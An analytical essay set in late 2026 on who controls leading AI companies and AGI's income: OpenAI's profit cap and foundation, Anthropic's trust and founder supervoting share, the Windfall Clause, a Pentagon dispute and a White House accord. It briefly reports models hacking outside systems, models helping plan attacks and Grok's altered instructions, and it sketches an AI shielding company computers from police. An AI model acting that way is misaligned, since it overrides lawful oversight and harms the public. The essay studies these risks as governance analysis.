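No company has a secure lead. In early November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests into one capability score. The previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was five points lower, a gap equal to about four months of progress at the recent rate of about 14 points a year. But by 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly drawn level, as Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Neither model is AGI. When Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, none completed any task to the standard it expects of its employees.

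In most of these companies, a handful of people could decide what the AI is for:

| Company | Who chooses the board | Their economic stake |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | About 26% in October 2025 |
| Anthropic | A trust picks four directors, and the seven founders can pick the other three | None for the trust, about 9% for the founders |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold just over half the votes | About 6% |
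| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds more than 61% of the votes | 14% |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes | The largest individual stake |

Page and Brin no longer run Google, but its chief executive answers to a board that they could replace. Musk and Zuckerberg each run the company they control, so only the courts and the government have authority over them. OpenAI and Anthropic set out to be governed differently, and their structures are the best test of whether a company can place binding limits on itself.

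Chinese developers answer to the state as well as to their owners. Rules from 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and a 2017 law obliges every organisation to support intelligence work when asked. The state also sometimes takes a small stake in a developer. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. This does not mean that officials direct research from day to day, and DeepSeek's founder owns most of his company. But a Chinese founder who refused an order from the party leadership could not appeal to an independent court.

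### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI's founders argued about who would control AGI in September 2017, while they were negotiating over a for-profit arm that Elon Musk, a co-founder, wanted to run. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to Musk on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that the proposed structure would give Musk a path to absolute control. In the same email, Sutskever asked Sam Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk left the board in early 2018.

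The *OpenAI Charter* (2018) publicly committed OpenAI to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI also promised to stop competing and help if a careful rival came close to building AGI first. The charter did not say who could take OpenAI to court for breaking it.

OpenAI's 2019 profit cap had more force because it was part of the investors' contracts. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything more would go to the nonprofit. The cap would reduce investors' returns only if OpenAI became extremely profitable, which is when sharing the benefits of AGI would matter most.

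OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares. To compare the two arrangements, suppose the investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion:

| Total returns | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
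|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $1,000 trillion | $999 trillion | $260 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, and far worse if OpenAI ends up with a large part of the world's income. The table slightly understates the new arrangement's value to the nonprofit because it omits a warrant that gives the nonprofit extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. But the nonprofit's stake also shrinks whenever OpenAI issues new shares to other investors.

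Altman had explained in May 2025 why OpenAI was removing the cap. He wrote that it made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. His description of today's market is reasonable, but the cap was insurance against one company dominating, which is still possible even if it now seems unlikely. If OpenAI did pull far ahead, its shareholders would have no reason to bring the cap back.

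#### What the foundation can do

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can appoint and dismiss all the company's directors. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, but it reversed this in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. Their agreement with OpenAI also lets a safety committee of the foundation halt the release of a model.

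In this case, outsiders with legal powers changed what a leading AI company did, and they could act again if it broke the agreement. They could also relax the agreement, and one critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of selling shares to the public, he would not be surprised to see the company ask them to. A more immediate weakness is that much of the supervision consists of people supervising themselves, because the foundation's board began with nearly the same members as the company's, including Altman.

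An earlier board tried to use its powers in November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The employees had leverage over the board, despite its legal authority, because the company could not operate without them. If AI did the research, a threat to resign would carry little weight, and whoever the AI obeyed might win such a dispute.

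### Anthropic's trust and its founders' shares

Several of Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, and they wanted a board that investors could not control. They created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees are meant to balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. They do this by choosing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees do not manage the company or set its strategy.

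The trust's appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026, according to Kingston, a business ethics professor. Critics had also doubted that the trust had real power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped to design the trust, calls it "a kind of modest experiment" and describes a failsafe that let a large enough majority of stockholders change it. The required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders did not know how large that majority was. In October 2026 they still could not check, because the trust agreement was not public, as loops (2026) complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

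#### What the share offering changed

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its new charter gave the seven founders control of the general shareholder vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed for the sale, describes a single special share that belongs to a company the founders own. The share carries 50.1 per cent of that vote, however many other shares exist, and no right to any profit. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the vote elects three of the seven directors, while the trust still elects four. Before the sale, holders of ordinary shares had elected two directors and outside investors one.

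The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' supervoting power was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. The offering did insulate them. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google owns 13.4 per cent, but their shares carry no general vote. Members of the public who buy shares can vote, but according to the filing they will generally be unable to affect the result.

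Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as also letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees, who have a special class of voting shares, agree. On this reading, the power to override the trustees now rests largely with people inside the company. That protects Anthropic's purpose from investors who only want profit, but it removes some protection against the founders themselves.

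No single founder holds this power. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders, and the share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes these rules. The trust's own share has no expiry date, so the trustees will probably become more powerful as founders leave. The existing trustees choose new ones, which keeps investors out but also means that nobody outside the trust can vote off a bad trustee.

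Suppliers have a different kind of influence through their contracts, which set when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner has no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to put pressure on Anthropic. Zinner puts Anthropic's future commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $71 billion due within a year. Regardless of who is on its board, a company that cannot pay for its computers will not control AGI for long.

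#### Giving away the money and keeping the votes

Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares. Lichtenberg reports that they own about 240 million shares each, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. If they keep the pledge, each would give away about $16 billion, or $112 billion in total, which would put them far ahead of nearly all other American billionaires as donors.

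After giving away four-fifths of their shares, the seven would own about 2 per cent of the company but still control the general vote, with 50.1 per cent of the votes. They may also keep some voting power over the shares they give away. Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

A respectable reason for this design is that the founders can stay in control without keeping their shares. The design also shows that people can give away a great deal of money without sharing any power. Anthropic has put another 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. These shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, and they also carry no general vote.

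### The Windfall Clause

Pledges by founders cover only the founders' own shares. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies themselves sign contracts, long before they had AGI, promising to give away part of any profits large enough to make up a noticeable fraction of the world's output.

Suppose the clause takes nothing from profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. If world output is $100 trillion, a company with profits of $5 trillion would owe 1 per cent of $0.9 trillion plus 20 per cent of $4 trillion. The total is $809 billion, or about $100 for each person on Earth.

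| World output | Company's profits | Payment | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion | $150 billion | $0.5 billion | 6 cents |
| $100 trillion | $5 trillion | $809 billion | About $100 |
| $10,000 trillion | $5,000 trillion | About $2,180 trillion | About $270,000 |

The last row describes a company that earns half of all income in a world a hundred times as rich as ours. The clause would make everyone wealthy, even if the company's owners did not want to share.

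The idea is clever mainly because signing early is cheap. If a company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning $5 trillion a year, the clause costs it an expected $0.8 billion a year, and it might gain more than that in goodwill. If the profits arrived, the clause would become very expensive. A court would then have to enforce it against one of the richest organisations in history, which could move its profits abroad, spend them on computers so that it reported no profit, or keep its best AI for its own use.

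No leading AI company is known to have adopted the clause. OpenAI's profit cap came closest, but the more valuable OpenAI became, the more its investors had to gain from ending the cap.

### A government that wanted fewer limits

Governments can enforce promises that companies no longer want to keep, but they also have their own aims. In February 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to let the armed forces use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep its military contracts but refused to drop two limits, which barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

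The dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons was an early, small version of a much larger one, because these are the two uses most likely to free a ruler from needing other people. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it contained similar protections.

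Anthropic sued, and on 27 August a federal court in northern California ruled that the supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Anthropic acted on its stated motives here even though doing so hurt the company, which is better evidence of those motives than any charter. But its refusal kept only its own models out of those uses, and the department had other suppliers. The dispute is also uncomfortable for anyone worried about private power, because a chief executive was deciding what an elected government could do with a weapon. The court ruled on how the government had punished a company for disagreeing, but did not settle who should make that decision. The ruling's protection lasts only as long as governments obey courts.

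#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of the leading American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the company signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page accord asks for four layers of checks on the most advanced models. These include internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

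Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord's text allows for later laws. The reported terms deal with safety and do not cover who owns AGI or who receives the income from it.

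This approach relies heavily on the companies, as news on the day of the signing showed. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

Two companies have since gone further than the accord requires. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, the kind of access its own employees have, and agreed not to veto their reports, though it can demand narrow redactions. OpenAI made similar agreements with four organisations in November but can ask them to delay publication. Outsiders with this access might notice if someone secretly trained a model to serve a particular person or group, and could then warn the public, but they would have no power to dismiss anyone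 at the company.

#### Public funds that own AI shares

A government could also claim part of the income by owning shares. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI produces. Anthropic included national funds with AI holdings in a list of policy ideas in 2025. Such a fund would need legislation and many shares, and neither company has offered to give up a fixed portion of its own.

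The sums are modest for now. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, so a tenth would have been worth $150 billion, or roughly $440 for each American. The company does not plan to pay dividends, as Mowshowitz notes, so the fund could distribute cash only by selling shares. If Anthropic one day earned 5 per cent of a world output of $10,000 trillion and paid it all out, the same tenth would give each American about $147,000 a year and the other 96 per cent of the world's people nothing.

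The US government has shown that it is willing to hold shares in technology companies. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, with no seat on the board and a promise to vote with management on most questions. A stake on those terms gives a government money but very little control. Whether that suited citizens would depend on which they feared more, the government or the company.

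### What the models are told to refuse

AI companies could make a seizure of power harder by training their models to refuse to help with one. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how its models should behave, tells Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that rulers have always needed. It says Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier can refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things the document forbids absolutely.

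The model should judge whether a bid for power is legitimate by how the person is gaining it, whether elections, courts or a free press could still check them, and whether they are acting openly. These criteria are sensible and easy to apply to a story about robots surrounding the White House, but they are harder to apply to a president who has an emergency law and a compliant parliament, or to a user who reveals only a small part of the plan.

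OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec*, is less specific about coups. It says that humanity should control how AI is used, and that OpenAI will not let its models be used to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance or erode participation in civic life.

There is little public evidence on whether models obey such rules when someone asks for help with a real seizure of power. The closest results concern other kinds of misuse. In August 2025, after Anthropic and OpenAI had tested each other's models, Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with harmful requests, including requests for help planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI's o3 was much more resistant. All three models are now old. Also, a model that refuses to plan a bombing might still help draft an unconstitutional decree, because that looks like ordinary office work.

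The behaviour of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's xAI, is more worrying evidence because it involves people inside the company. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed its instructions without authorisation. Two months later, users found that a new version sometimes searched for Musk's own opinions before answering questions on disputed subjects. Neither episode was a plot, and both were discovered quickly because the changes were clumsy. But the first episode showed that one person could alter what a leading AI told millions of people, and a subtler change might have gone unnoticed.

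A rule that a company trains into a model also cannot bind the company for long. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its mainline models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. If one model refused a chief executive's order, the executive could have another trained without the rule. This would require help from engineers, some of whom might object or tell the newspapers. Once AI could do the training without engineers, the rule would protect the public only if the AI also refused to build a more obedient successor.

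### What their leaders say about control

Altman has spoken more directly about concentrated control than most of his rivals. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, he said that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". In April, after a petrol bomb attack on his house, he compared the wish to be the one who controls AGI to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*. He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring, and keeping the democratic process more powerful than companies.

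Altman gives up little by holding this opinion, because OpenAI makes money by selling AI to as many people as possible. His conduct has only partly matched the opinion. OpenAI offers powerful models to anyone with a modest subscription, and it has kept a nonprofit in charge of the company, though under pressure. But it has also removed its profit cap and, like its main rivals, has stronger models that it has not released.

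In November 2026 the debate shifted to whether people should be in control at all. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decisions to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, both argued for keeping humans in charge. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). Axios stood by its report.

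Handing decisions to AI could still leave a small group in control, because somebody would have to choose the AI and its values. The obvious candidates are the companies that train it. Keeping "humans in charge" is also ambiguous, since the phrase covers both a dictator with an obedient superintelligence and a world of working democracies. Amodei's reference to democratic processes is more useful than either position because it specifies which humans would be in charge.

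### Which promises would bind a controller

AI companies have abandoned several promises once they became inconvenient. Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation, but it had dropped that status by May 2024. In February 2025 Google deleted its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. A year later Anthropic weakened its best-known safety policy. It had promised to stop training more powerful models unless it had adequate protections in place, but decided it could not keep this promise alone while its competitors went ahead. Not all of the reasons were bad, but each company could end its promise without anyone else's permission.

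Even while a company keeps its public benefit status, few people can enforce it. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose. Losing a job to Claude, or living under a government that misused it, would not give someone the right to bring such a suit.

| Commitment | Who could enforce it | How a controller could escape it |
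|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody | Ignore it |
| Founders' giving pledges | Public opinion | Delay the gifts, or decide not to make them |
| Models' rules against helping to seize power | The company that trains them | Train a model without the rules |
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees, through the four directors they choose | Win over the trustees, or possibly outvote them with the employees' help |
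| OpenAI's agreement with two states | Two attorneys general | Persuade them to relax it, or get help from a friendlier government |
| Windfall Clause, if a company signed it | Courts | Hide the profits, or never sell the best AI |
| Shares already given to an independent charity or public fund | The new owner, through the courts | Withhold dividends, or defy the courts |

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's agreement would probably restrain a chief executive today, since each gives real powers to people who do not work for that executive. Gifts already made are a stronger restraint, because a founder can reconsider a pledge but cannot take back shares transferred to an independent charity. Anthropic's founders could therefore make their pledge much more credible by giving away the pledged shares now, along with their votes.

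Every commitment in the table that is backed by more than public opinion depends on people carrying out the decisions of a court, a state government or a board. Someone who controlled an AI that could protect the company's computers from the police could ignore all of these commitments. The most useful commitments are therefore those that keep anyone from gaining that power, such as outside checks on whom the AI obeys, and they must be working before AGI arrives.
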